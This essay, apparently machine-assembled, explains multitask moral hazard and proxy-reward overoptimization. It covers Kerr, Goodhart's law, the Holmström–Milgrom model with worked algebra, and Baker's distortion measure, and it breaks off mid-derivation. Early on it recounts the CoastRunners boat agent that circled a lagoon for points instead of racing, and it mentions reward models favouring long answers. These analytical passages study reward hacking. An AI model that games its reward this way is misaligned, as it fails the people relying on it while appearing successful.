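# Multitask moral hazard and the overoptimization of proxy rewards in AI

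## Rewarding A while hoping for B: the problem and its informal maxims

Multitask moral hazard is a problem in the economics of incentives. It arises when one person does several kinds of work for another, who can measure and pay for only some of them. Paying for the measurable work may draw effort away from the rest. The overoptimization of proxy rewards is a closely related problem in artificial intelligence. Engineers train a system to maximize a number that stands in for what they want, and past some point the result gets worse as the number rises. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of multitask moral hazard in 1991, and AI researchers later proved comparable theorems about proxy rewards. Management scholars, social scientists and a central banker have written about similar problems less formally, in maxims and anecdotes, some of them before 1991.

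### A teacher and a boat

Suppose a school district pays a teacher a bonus for each point her pupils' test scores rise. The district's officials care about the scores, but they also care whether the pupils learn to write an argument, stay curious and get on with one another, none of which the test covers. The teacher has limited time and patience, so test practice leaves her less of both for everything else, and the bonus gives her a reason to choose the practice. The Holmström–Milgrom model formalizes this argument.

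The AI case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe training a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and adjusts toward those that earn a higher numerical reward. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect performance in the race well enough. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20 percent above that of human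 players.

OpenAI reported that circling earned more points than any normal run of the course could, so nothing had malfunctioned. DeepMind (2020) later cited the boat as an example of how reward shaping can go wrong. Reward shaping gives intermediate rewards to make a goal easier to learn, and in this case those rewards changed which behaviour was optimal.

Economists call the party that wants something done the principal, and the party whose actions bring it about the agent. The district is a principal, as were OpenAI's researchers; the teacher and the boat program are agents. The true objective is everything the principal values about the outcome. The proxy objective is the one the agent actually gets, and an unmeasured attribute is anything the principal values that the proxy leaves out, such as curiosity in the classroom or finishing the race. The signal on which the agent's pay or reward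 depends is the performance measure. In the simplest schemes,

pay = fixed salary + *a* × measured performance,

and the number *a* is the incentive strength. A teacher for whom *a* is $50 earns $50 more for each extra point.

Moral hazard arises when the principal cannot observe the agent's actions, or cannot base a contract on them, and must reward an imperfect signal instead. Officials, for example, cannot sit in on every lesson. The boat is a less obvious case, because Clark and Amodei could watch it going in circles. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing a reward function to writing a contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. People routinely fail to write one because they cannot foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and a court could not verify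 some of what matters. Designers of reward functions face much the same obstacles, which is why Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

The remaining terms describe what goes wrong. Effort substitution occurs when an agent shifts effort from unrewarded to rewarded tasks because doing more of one makes the other harder to do, as with the teacher's afternoon. Distortion is the degree to which a performance measure rewards tasks out of proportion to their value to the principal. Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where further gains on it reduce the true objective. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on its reward but fails the purpose the reward stood for, as the boat did.

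### Kerr's folly

The management scholar Steven Kerr gave this problem a memorable name in a 1975 article in the *Academy of Management Journal*. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) revises that article with newer cases. It starts from the familiar observation that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting activities that aren't. Kerr faults the people who set the rewards, because they reward behavior they would like to discourage and fail to reward the behavior they want.

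Of Kerr's examples, university professors are the closest to the teacher. Society hopes that they will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research. Teaching prizes are few and bring little money, bad teaching is rarely punished, and other universities are more impressed by publications than by a good classroom record, which is harder to document. Kerr concludes that professors act rationally when they concentrate on research to the detriment of their students. Students are also rational in pursuing grades over learning, because grades help them get into graduate school and find jobs whatever they have learned. Fraternities therefore keep files of old examinations, and some people make a living writing term papers for students.

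Kerr's military example compares the rules for when soldiers could go home. In the Second World War, a soldier went home when the war was won, so obeying a dangerous order at least served his own aim. In Vietnam, he went home when his tour of duty ended, whether or not the war was won, and a mutineer was far more likely to be given rest than punished. Kerr admits to some oversimplification, and the caveat is warranted because the two wars differed in many other ways.

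Some of the cases concern errors. A doctor who pronounces a healthy person sick gains income and a steady customer, while one who sends a sick person home risks guilt, embarrassment and a lawsuit. For the 1995 version Kerr added Broward County, Florida, where court-appointed psychiatrists received $325 for judging an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for judging the same person competent. Of 598 proceedings that began and ended in 1993, 570, or 95 percent, closed with a verdict of incapacity. We cannot tell from this figure how much the fee mattered, because Kerr offers no comparison with a county that paid a flat fee, and people presumably start such proceedings mostly when they have grounds for concern.

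The richest example comes from the group health claims division of a large insurance company in the eastern United States. Its managers wanted surgical claims paid accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Policyholders protested underpayments but tended to keep quiet about overpayments, so the count mostly missed overpayments. New clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

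A separate fault of the division's pay scheme was that it rewarded attendance more than good work. Outstanding employees, of whom each section could have at most two, got a 5 percent raise. Nearly everyone else got 4 percent, and a worker guilty of gross negligence got 3. Excellent work therefore added one percentage point to the usual raise, while three absences or late arrivals within six months cost an employee the entire raise, a loss four or five times as large. The company was "hoping for performance, while rewarding attendance". The rule also distorted attendance, because it counted occasions and ignored their length. A worker near the limit did best to prolong one absence until an earlier one had dropped out of the six-month window.

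The more systematic evidence in the 1975 article came from the insurer and a Midwestern manufacturer. At the manufacturer, Kerr surveyed employees about which kinds of conduct they expected their superiors to approve. The 1995 version condenses these data into a short table of common follies, such as hoping for candour but rewarding agreement with the boss, or hoping for ambitious goals but rewarding people for meeting the goals they set. A survey of expected approval records what employees believe about rewards, but doesn't show how far their behaviour followed. Kerr doesn't claim much for the data; in a postscript he recalls adding "a bit of the great academic cure-all, data" as a compromise with reviewers who disliked his tone.

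He names four causes. The first two concern measurement. Managers are drawn to simple, quantifiable standards, and they overweight the visible parts of a job, such as baskets scored, against the less visible parts, such as passes to teammates. The third is hypocrisy. Sometimes the rewarder is getting exactly what he wants and only professes to want something else. The fourth is a concern for morality or equity over efficiency. For example, fixed tours of duty spread the risk of war more fairly, and an army might accept some loss of fighting spirit to achieve that.

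Kerr advises managers first to find out what their organization currently rewards, which he expects to surprise them, and then to change the formal system until it reinforces the behaviour they want. He grants that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about their work without any formal reward, but writes that in such cases the rewarder is merely "a fortunate bystander". His advice is sound and cheap for the insurer, which can audit a sample of overpayments and tie more of the raise to the quality of the work. It is less help to a university whose administrators already know that they reward research and have no trustworthy way of measuring teaching. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticizes much of the accounting literature that followed Kerr for reducing the reward system to incentive pay and treating measuring and paying for a behaviour as enough to obtain it.

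A more basic objection is that the inconsistency may be deliberate and sensible. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that modern organizations, including those Kerr criticized, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A police department's official culture is about fighting crime, but much of its useful work resembles social work, so a chief who rewarded only what the official goals mention would harm both the force and the public. A government in post-communist Eastern Europe that was committed to cleaning up the environment might need to support a heavily polluting factory for a time. In a matrix organization, an employee answers to both a product manager and the head of a specialist function, and nobody can make their demands fully consistent. Boettger and Greer would rather teach people to handle such conflicts than have the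 organization try to abolish them. They read Kerr as working toward an organization in which "no one needs goodness", a goal they consider impossible to achieve and demeaning to the organization's members.

Boettger and Greer are right that a mismatch between reward and hope does not by itself prove a mistake, and Kerr partly concedes this in his remarks on equity. But in their three situations, the principal's own goals conflict. Overpayment served no second goal for the insurance managers, who relied on a count of complaints that missed half the errors. Boettger and Greer's remedy also depends on agents having some judgment to contribute beyond what the reward specifies, which a police officer has and the boat program lacked.

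### Goodhart's law and its relatives

The best-known maxim in this area began in monetary policy. Charles Goodhart recounts its origin in *Whither Now?* (1997). He joined the Bank of England in 1968, and his superiors asked him to estimate a demand-for-money function, an equation that predicts how much money people will hold, given their incomes and interest rates. The results, published in 1970, looked quite stable for both narrow money (M1) and a broader aggregate that included interest-bearing deposits (£M3). The Bank used them as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending, because if the equation held, officials could control the growth of money through interest rates alone.

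The limits ended in 1971, and within a couple of years the £M3 equation had broken down. Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the change of regime. Banks that were now free to compete raised their rates on large deposits so far that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing their loans. Critics blamed lax policy instead. The M1 equation kept working. Goodhart also noted that such equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst failure was almost always in the aggregate that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites similar evidence from Andersen's 1985 comparison of developed economies, in which each country's targeted aggregate related to the wider economy differently from its other aggregates.

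Goodhart turned the observation into a quip for a conference in Sydney in 1975. Goodhart's law, he said, was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He has since called it a "jocular footnote", and his encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), describes a throwaway line based on limited empirical observation and no deeper analysis. The entry contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the argument in economics that people behave differently when the method of controlling them changes, so relationships estimated under the old method stop holding. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that argument and goes a little further, because officials who have set a target also want to show that they met it. To claim success, they may adjust their own conduct or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

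The most quoted wording today comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on auditing in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's glossary for researchers, her immediate subject was examination performance. The social scientist Donald Campbell arguably stated a version before Goodhart did, according to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). Campbell held that the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor.

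Goodhart's, Strathern's and Campbell's maxims make different claims, though people treat them as one law. Goodhart's is about prediction, as when £M3 stopped forecasting incomes. Strathern's is about the quality of the measure. Only Campbell's includes the claim that the underlying activity gets worse, which is the claim at issue in the teacher's case. The district would have a much bigger problem if the children learned less than if test scores merely lost their value as evidence of learning.

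Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants by mechanism.

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. Height helps in basketball, but a coach who simply picks the tallest people will not get the best players.
- Extremal: selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
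- Causal: the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship between proxy and goal. Someone who builds many windmills where a model of wind speeds recommends them may slow the wind enough to invalidate the model.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the relationship. In a story from colonial India that may be legend, the British offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

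These variants can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a language-model example of the causal variant. Suppose that informative answers tend to be both long and good. A program that learns to score answers may then use length as a sign of quality, and selecting for high scores will produce longer answers that are no better. The paper predicts that this would look much like the regressional variant in experimental data. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's name, and argues that the list misses several categories, many of them best described as dynamics between a principal and an agent. The second objection has some force. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss incentives under the heading of cobra effects, but their sketch omits the cost of effort, so it cannot represent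 a teacher who gives up one valuable activity for another.

### What the maxims leave open

Whether rewarding a measured task harms or helps an unmeasured one depends on whether effort on the first makes the second harder or easier to do. Kerr dismisses the cliché that good research and good teaching go together, but if some professors' lectures do improve with every paper they write, a reward for publication would help their students. Neither Kerr's title nor Goodhart's law addresses how effort on one task affects the other.

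The maxims also don't describe how the loss changes as the reward grows stronger. In a later article, *Organizational Rewards*, Kerr describes an insurance company whose measurements were poor and whose raises hardly varied with performance. The poor measurements did little damage because so little money depended on them. When the firm made the rewards larger without fixing the measurements, employees began to game the numbers. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. Strathern's sentence covers both forms but gives no way to tell them apart.

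If stronger rewards can do more damage, it may be best in some jobs not to reward measured performance at all. Kerr comes close to this idea when he recalls President Carter's plan for merit pay in the federal civil service, which stalled when it emerged that no measurements existed to show who deserved it. But he still thinks the plan was a good idea. In his remark about the fortunate bystander, he also favors formal rewards, treating them as management and unrewarded diligence as luck. A principal whose employees already care about the unmeasured part of their work might prefer to pay them a flat salary and preserve that diligence. Whether this is wise depends on how much effort they would supply without a bonus and what the bonus would displace.

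Kerr denies that any principal has a measure that cannot be improved. By his principles, anyone with an unsolvable measurement problem has failed to define what they are trying to accomplish. He reports that General Electric learned to measure and reward even "empowerment" once its managers had described it in terms of specific behaviour. This is good advice when a measure is as carelessly chosen as a count of complaint letters. Clark and Amodei drew a different lesson from their boat example. They wrote that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent to do, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the same holds for contracts between people. This leaves the question of what a principal can do when the measure has to stay as it is.

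## The Holmström–Milgrom model: why rewarding one task can starve another

A principal who has only a poor measure of performance can tie less pay to it, or none. Most employers seem to do this. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) remarks that firms use performance pay "rather sparingly" and that most employees receive fixed pay. Economists of the 1980s had trouble explaining this, because their theory of incentives implied that firms should use bonuses almost everywhere.

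That theory gave the agent a single task. Paying her by results makes her work harder, but it also exposes her income to luck, and if she dislikes risk the principal has to compensate her for bearing it. The best incentive strength balances the two effects. When each unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal, it is

*a* = 1 / (1 + rσ²C″).

Here r measures the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the noise in the performance measure, and C″ is how quickly extra effort gets harder for her as she does more. If the product of the three is 0.25, *a* is 0.8, and the agent should keep 80 cents of every extra dollar she brings in. More noise or more dislike of risk lowers her share, but never to zero. In this theory, a flat wage makes sense only if the principal gives up on motivating the agent.

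In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) called it a puzzle that employment contracts so often specify fixed wages. Prendergast (1999), surveying the evidence, reports that output responds strongly to performance pay, so workers' indifference to money does not explain it. Noisy performance measures do not always explain it either. Holmström and Milgrom note that home remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and miserable for the homeowner, and anyone can check a completion date. Contracts for commercial buildings often do include such clauses. A theory based only on the completion date has no obvious way to account for this difference, so Holmström and Milgrom looked at the builder's other tasks.

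### Efforts, costs and pay

Their model allows for any number of tasks and measures, but two tasks are enough to show how it works. Let t₁ be the effort that the teacher of the previous section puts into test practice, and t₂ the effort she puts into everything the test omits. The district values the results at B(t₁, t₂). The work costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂), a sum of money that stands for fatigue, lost evenings and whatever else she gives up. The district cannot observe either effort. It sees only the test scores,

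x = t₁ + ε,

where ε is random noise with an average of zero and variance σ². Her pay is s + *a*x, where s is her salary.

The noise makes her pay uncertain. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points and *a* is $50, her pay varies by $500 for reasons she can't control. Holmström and Milgrom assume a form of risk aversion (exponential utility) and of noise (the normal distribution) under which this uncertainty is exactly as bad for her as losing a fixed sum of ½r*a*²σ². Doubling the bonus therefore quadruples the cost of the risk. Her pay and effort together are worth as much to her as a certain payment of

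s + *a*t₁ − C(t₁, t₂) − ½r*a*²σ².

The district, which does not mind risk, expects to get B(t₁, t₂) − s − *a*t₁. If we add the two expressions, the salary and the bonus cancel, leaving a joint surplus of

B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½r*a*²σ².

The salary only divides this surplus between them. The district does best by choosing the *a* that maximizes the surplus, then setting the salary just high enough for the teacher to take the job. If the bonus imposes extra effort or risk on her, the district has to pay her a higher salary to compensate.

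Holmström and Milgrom concede that a linear pay rule seems ad hoc, but they defend it with a result they published in 1987. They proved that a linear rule is the best possible one when an agent can watch her results accumulate and adjust her effort as she goes, given the risk aversion and noise described above. For example, a saleswoman whose bonus depends on reaching a monthly target has reason to hold sales over to the next month once she has reached it or has no hope of doing so. A constant rate per sale gives her the same reason to sell every day. The argument fits piece rates and commissions paid over a month or perhaps a year, and they admit to stretching it beyond that.

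The teacher takes the pay rule as given and chooses her efforts. Write C₁ and C₂ for what one more unit of each task costs her. She stops adding test practice when another unit would cost her as much as the bonus it earns, and she stops adding other teaching when another unit would begin to be a burden:

C₁ = *a* and C₂ = 0.

The second condition contains a zero because no measure rewards the other teaching. The zero also implies that she does some of this work for no extra money, because she enjoys it or thinks she ought to.

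### The best bonus when the principal can measure only one task

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the district of one more unit of each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the cost of a further unit of each task rises as the teacher does more of that task. C₁₂ is the amount that one more unit of either task adds to the cost of a further unit of the other.

Suppose the district raises the bonus by a small amount Δ*a*. The teacher still wants C₂ to equal zero, so her changes in effort must satisfy C₁₂Δt₁ + C₂₂Δt₂ = 0, or

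Δt₂ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂)Δt₁.

She also wants C₁ to rise in step with the bonus, so C₁₁Δt₁ + C₁₂Δt₂ = Δ*a*. Substituting for Δt₂ gives

Δt₁ = Δ*a* / (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂).

Now consider the joint surplus. Each extra unit of test practice is worth B₁ and costs the teacher *a*, a net gain of B₁ − *a*. Each unit of other teaching that she adds or drops is worth B₂, with no offsetting cost because C₂ is zero. The extra risk costs r*a*σ²Δ*a*. At the best bonus a small change neither raises nor lowers the surplus, so

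(B₁ − *a*)Δt₁ + B₂Δt₂ − r*a*σ²Δ*a* = 0.

Putting in the two expressions for the changes in effort and solving for *a* gives

*a* = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

Holmström and Milgrom reach the same result from a general formula for many tasks by letting the noise in the second task's measure grow without limit.

The numerator is the value of one more unit of test practice after allowing for its effect on the rest of her teaching. For each unit of practice she adds, she gives up C₁₂/C₂₂ units of other teaching, each worth B₂. The sign of C₁₂ matters most. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes in the teacher's cost. An afternoon of drilling makes it harder to prepare a debate afterwards, and this effort substitution lowers the best bonus. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements, and drilling makes the other preparation easier, perhaps because marking practice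 tests shows her what her pupils have misunderstood. The bonus then increases both kinds of teaching and should be larger. If C₁₂ is zero, the second task drops out, leaving the one-task formula with B₁ in place of 1.

The denominator accounts for risk. The expression in parentheses is small when the teacher responds strongly to a bonus, which means the district gets a lot of extra practice for a given amount of risk. Any interaction between the tasks, positive or negative, makes her more responsive, because she can adjust her other teaching to make the practice less burdensome.

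Holmström and Milgrom write that substitution reduces the best bonus. That is always true without noise, but when the measure is very noisy and the unmeasured task has little value, the greater responsiveness can raise the best bonus instead, an exception they don't discuss. For example, with B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0.1, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and rσ² = 10, the best *a* rises from 0.09 to 0.20 as C₁₂ goes from 0 to 0.8. In the teacher's case, the usual conclusion is safe because the untested skills matter a great deal.

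Holmström gives a quick argument for paying less than the full value of a measured task when the tasks are substitutes. Suppose the district has set *a* equal to B₁, as it would if test practice were the whole job and the measure were perfect. The district loses almost nothing on the first task by lowering the bonus slightly, because the value of the last unit of practice only just offset the teacher's effort. But the cut makes her other teaching easier to supply, and an extra unit of that is worth B₂ to the district and no burden to her. So the district gains from a small cut. Employers can encourage a task by rewarding it or by rewarding competing tasks less, but only the second method is available for a task nobody can measure, unless they change the job itself.

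The distinction between substitutes and complements concerns the agent's cost, not the value of the results. Kerr doubted the cliché that good research and good teaching go together, which could mean two things. Writing papers might make lectures easier to prepare, which would make C₁₂ negative and support a bonus for publication. Or a university might value good lectures more when well-known researchers give them. Holmström and Milgrom point out that this second kind of complementarity has no similar effect on the best incentive. It can change B₁ and B₂, but not how a professor responds to being paid for papers.

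The formula can give a negative value for *a*. If B₁ is less than B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, each unit of test practice displaces other teaching worth more than the practice itself, and the district would want to lower the teacher's pay as scores rise. But the teacher could then lower her pupils' scores without effort, so the district does best to set *a* at zero. Holmström and Milgrom note that this can happen even when the task is desirable and the measure is perfectly reliable, so noise is not needed to explain a flat wage.

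### A worked example

Let t₁ and t₂ now stand for departures from the teacher's baseline effort, which is the effort she would supply on a flat salary. A value of −0.5 for t₂ means half a unit less other teaching than she would have done without a bonus. Suppose her cost is

C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + γt₁t₂,

so that C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and C₁₂ = γ, with γ somewhere between −1 and 1. The district values a unit of each task at p₁ and p₂, and the scores contain no noise. The formula for the best bonus reduces to

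*a* = p₁ − γp₂.

If p₁ = p₂ = 1 and γ = 0.5, the condition C₂ = 0 becomes t₂ = −0.5t₁, so each extra unit of test practice takes half a unit from the rest of her teaching. The condition C₁ = *a* then gives t₁ = *a*/0.75. Relative to a flat salary, the district gains 2*a*/3 in value and the teacher bears an extra cost of 2*a*²/3, leaving a surplus of (2/3)*a*(1 − *a*).

| Incentive strength *a* | Test practice t₁ | Other teaching t₂ | Value to the district | Cost to the teacher | Surplus |
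|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.67 | −1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 | −1.33 |

The best bonus is 0.5, half of what a unit of practice is worth. With *a* at 1, which the one-task theory recommends for a perfect measure, the district might as well have paid a flat salary, and with *a* at 2 it does a good deal worse. (The last row assumes that her baseline includes at least 1.33 units of other teaching, or she would have nothing left to cut.)

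The best bonus for test practice alone yields a surplus of 0.17, a quarter of what the district could get if it could measure both tasks perfectly. With perfect measurement, it would set both rates at 1, and the teacher would supply an extra 0.67 units of each task, for a surplus of 0.67. Noise reduces the surplus further and lowers the best bonus, which would fall to 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29, if rσ² were 1 instead of 0.

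In the table, the value to the district keeps rising with the bonus, even at *a* = 2, because the district values the extra test practice more than the teaching it displaces. The surplus turns negative because the teacher's job has become lopsided and exhausting, and the district has to raise her salary to keep her. The value itself falls only if the displaced teaching is worth more than the extra practice, which here requires p₂ to be above 2. With p₂ = 3, a bonus of 1 reduces the value to the district by 0.67, before counting any cost to the teacher.

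In the borderline case, p₂ = 2, the best bonus is 0. Each unit of practice is worth 1 but displaces half a unit of something worth 2 per unit, so a bonus adds to the teacher's burden without changing the total value of the results. The district should therefore pay a flat salary, even though the measure is perfect and the tested skills are valuable.

If the tasks are instead complements, with γ = −0.5 and p₂ = 1 again, the best bonus is 1.5, which is 50% more than the measured task is worth on its own. The teacher adds 2 units of test practice and, because the practice makes other teaching easier, 1 unit of that too. The surplus is 1.5, compared with 1.33 at a bonus of 1. A district that cut the bonus to avoid the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B would therefore reduce the surplus.

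### When any bonus is too much

As γ approaches 1, the teacher moves effort between her tasks more readily. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of only 0.1 raises test practice by 0.53 units and cuts other teaching by 0.47. In the limit, the tasks are perfect substitutes, and her cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. Most of Holmström and Milgrom's paper deals with this case.

Suppose first that the principal can measure both tasks, each with its own independent noise, and needs some of both. An agent who cares only about total hours will put them all into whichever task pays more. To get any of both, the principal must pay the same rate for each, and the rate that gives the largest surplus is

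*a* = V′ / [1 + r(σ₁² + σ₂²)C″],

where V′ is the value of one more well-divided hour, and σ₁² and σ₂² are the noise in the two measures. The bonus for the first task now depends on the noise in the second. If V′ and rC″ are both 1 and the first measure is perfect, the common rate is 0.5 when σ₂² is 1 and 0.1 when σ₂² is 9. This is why Holmström and Milgrom insist that nobody can work out the right incentive for an activity by studying that activity alone.

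If the second task has no measure, the common rate falls to zero. Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 1 proves this for the home contractor. Let t₁ be his effort toward finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and t₂ his effort on courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which she can't. (They number the tasks the other way round.) Both kinds of effort add to the job's value to the homeowner, B, but a job done with no care is worthless however quickly he finishes it, so B(t₁, 0) = 0. The contractor also doesn't mind working up to a point. His cost is zero at some positive total effort t̄, its lowest level, and rises beyond that. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage, with *a* = 0, even if the contractor is risk-neutral.

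The proof compares a fixed wage first with a positive bonus, then with a negative one. On a fixed wage, the contractor works t̄ hours and doesn't care how he divides them, so the homeowner can ask for the division that suits her best. The job has positive value, zero cost and no risk, so the surplus is positive.

With a positive bonus, the contractor can raise his pay without raising his cost by moving an hour from careful work to fast work. This is true however he divides his time, so he moves hours until none are left for careful work (t₂ = 0). The job is then worth nothing. Subtracting his cost and the cost of any risk leaves a surplus of at most zero, which is worse than the surplus under a fixed wage.

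With a negative bonus, the contractor avoids the measured task and spends his t̄ hours on the unmeasured one. The homeowner could have asked for that division under a fixed wage, without exposing him to risk, so she gains nothing. (The printed proof has him working fewer than t̄ hours in this case. He would work exactly t̄, and the conclusion stands.)

The argument doesn't require the contractor to dislike risk. Setting r to zero removes the cost of risk from the comparison but leaves the value of the neglected job at zero. In the one-task theory, by contrast, a risk-neutral agent would keep the full value of his output. The homeowner can't sell the contractor the full value of the job, because nobody can measure all of it.

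The proposition is extreme as a description of real contractors, because it implies that a bonus of one cent a day would end all courtesy. In the quadratic example, a small bonus shifts only a little effort. The proposition assumes that people regard the two kinds of work as perfectly interchangeable, which they rarely do. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge that this assumption is a simplification and that it rules out complements. Their formula with C₁₂ is a better guide to most jobs, while the proposition shows the effect at its most extreme.

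The assumption that the unmeasured task is essential is less important. In their next proposition, about employees who look after a firm's assets, Holmström and Milgrom replace it with the condition that the agent's baseline hours, divided as the principal wishes, produce more surplus than the best job consisting only of measured work. A fixed wage then beats any bonus. The condition always holds when the unmeasured task is essential, but it can also hold when the task is merely valuable.

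The model may also explain the puzzle about completion dates. Commercial construction is more standardized, so its buyers can specify and monitor quality, which makes it safer for them to reward speed. Homeowners can't, so they should not tie pay to the completion date. Holmström and Milgrom see the same pattern in manufacturing, where piece rates are fairly rare and firms that use them often check quality carefully. They offer these as general observations, without data. They also mention that homeowners often change the design partway through, and each change would void a deadline, which could also help explain the difference.

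### The work an agent does unpaid

Proposition 1 would be of little interest if the contractor did no work on a fixed wage. If he disliked even the first hour of work, he would do nothing without a bonus, and with a bonus for speed he would do a fast but worthless job. A contract with *a* = 0 would still be no worse than the alternatives, but only because no contract in this class would be worth signing. A flat wage is a sensible way to get the house finished only if t̄ is positive.

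The formula for the best bonus has the same requirement. It uses the condition C₂ = 0, which can hold at a positive t₂ only if the agent is willing to do some of the unmeasured work without pay. If every unit of every task is a burden from the start, she never does the unmeasured task, so a bonus on the measured task can't draw effort away from it. The best contract is then the one-task contract, with a positive bonus. The model's argument against bonuses therefore applies only to agents who would do some of the unmeasured work without them.

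Economists had usually ignored this kind of motivation, and Holmström and Milgrom explain why in a footnote. In a one-task model, the amount of work an agent would do for nothing has no effect on the best contract, so theorists could assume it was zero. With several tasks, the amount matters a great deal. Some later work keeps the older assumption, including *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (2024), which sets up a multitask problem where the agent's cost rises with every bit of effort. The assumption is less limiting there because the principal has a noisy signal for each task and can reward them all.

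A made-up example gives a rough idea of how much unpaid work is enough. Suppose the tasks are perfect substitutes, there is no noise, and the results are worth 2√t₁ + 2√t₂, so that each task has diminishing returns but neither is essential. The agent's cost is ½(t₁ + t₂ − t̄)². On a fixed wage he works t̄ hours and divides them evenly, as the principal asks, but with a bonus he works longer and does only the measured task.

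If t̄ is 1, the fixed wage yields a surplus of 2.83 and the best bonus yields 2.36. If t̄ is 0.2, the fixed wage yields 1.26 and the best bonus yields 1.69. The two surpluses are equal when t̄ is about 0.47. An employer whose workers would do very little without a bonus should therefore pay for the work she can measure and accept that the rest won't get done. If they would do a lot without one, she should pay a fixed wage and tell them what she wants. Kerr's remark about the fortunate bystander doesn't address this choice.

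The case for flat pay also assumes that the agent follows instructions. On a fixed wage, an agent who finds all hours of work alike has no reason to prefer one way of dividing them, and Holmström and Milgrom suppose that he then does what the principal would like. *Gaussian Agency problems with memory and Linear Contracts* (2022) treats this indifference as a drawback, because a cost that depends only on total effort does not determine how much effort the agent should put into each task. It uses a quadratic cost instead. In practice, too, a teacher on a flat salary may like drilling spelling words and dislike running debates, and she might not change her lessons much to suit the district.

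Finally, the model holds the agent's tastes fixed. The function C is the same whatever the district pays, so a bonus reduces other teaching only by making test practice more attractive. The teacher would cut back her other teaching by more than the formula predicts if the bonus also made her resent her job or see it as a matter of points and dollars, and she might cut back by less if it made her feel appreciated. The theory also doesn't determine how large t̄ is for actual teachers or builders, or whether C₁₂ is positive for their tasks.

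## Measures that overlap imperfectly with value: distortion as an angle

The test in the Holmström–Milgrom example measured only some of the teacher's work. A measure can also cover everything the principal cares about but weight it wrongly. Suppose the district's test covers both arithmetic and writing but has more arithmetic questions, so an extra hour of arithmetic drill raises the score by two points and an extra hour of writing practice raises it by one. The officials think an hour of writing practice is worth twice as much as an hour of drill, but a bonus per point will still push the teacher toward arithmetic.

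In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, the economist George Baker (1992) showed that contracts paying the agent for something other than the principal's objective generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. Feltham and Xie developed a version with several tasks and several measures in *The Accounting Review* in 1994. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, Baker (2002) reduced the quality of a performance measure to its distortion, expressed as an angle, and its risk.

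### The best bonus for a distorted measure

The list t = (t₁, t₂) gives the teacher's efforts, with arithmetic first and each effort counted relative to what she would do on a flat salary. The list f gives the value to the district of a unit of each task, and g gives how much a unit of each adds to the score. In the example, f = (1, 2) and g = (2, 1). The value of her work is f·t = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂, and her measured performance is g·t = g₁t₁ + g₂t₂. Her cost of effort is ½|t|² = ½(t₁² + t₂²). This cost has no interaction term, so any distortion below comes from the measure and not from effort substitution.

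With a bonus of *a* per point and no noise, she maximizes *a*(g·t) − ½|t|². One more unit of drill earns her *a*g₁ and costs her t₁, so she stops when the two are equal. The same goes for writing, which gives

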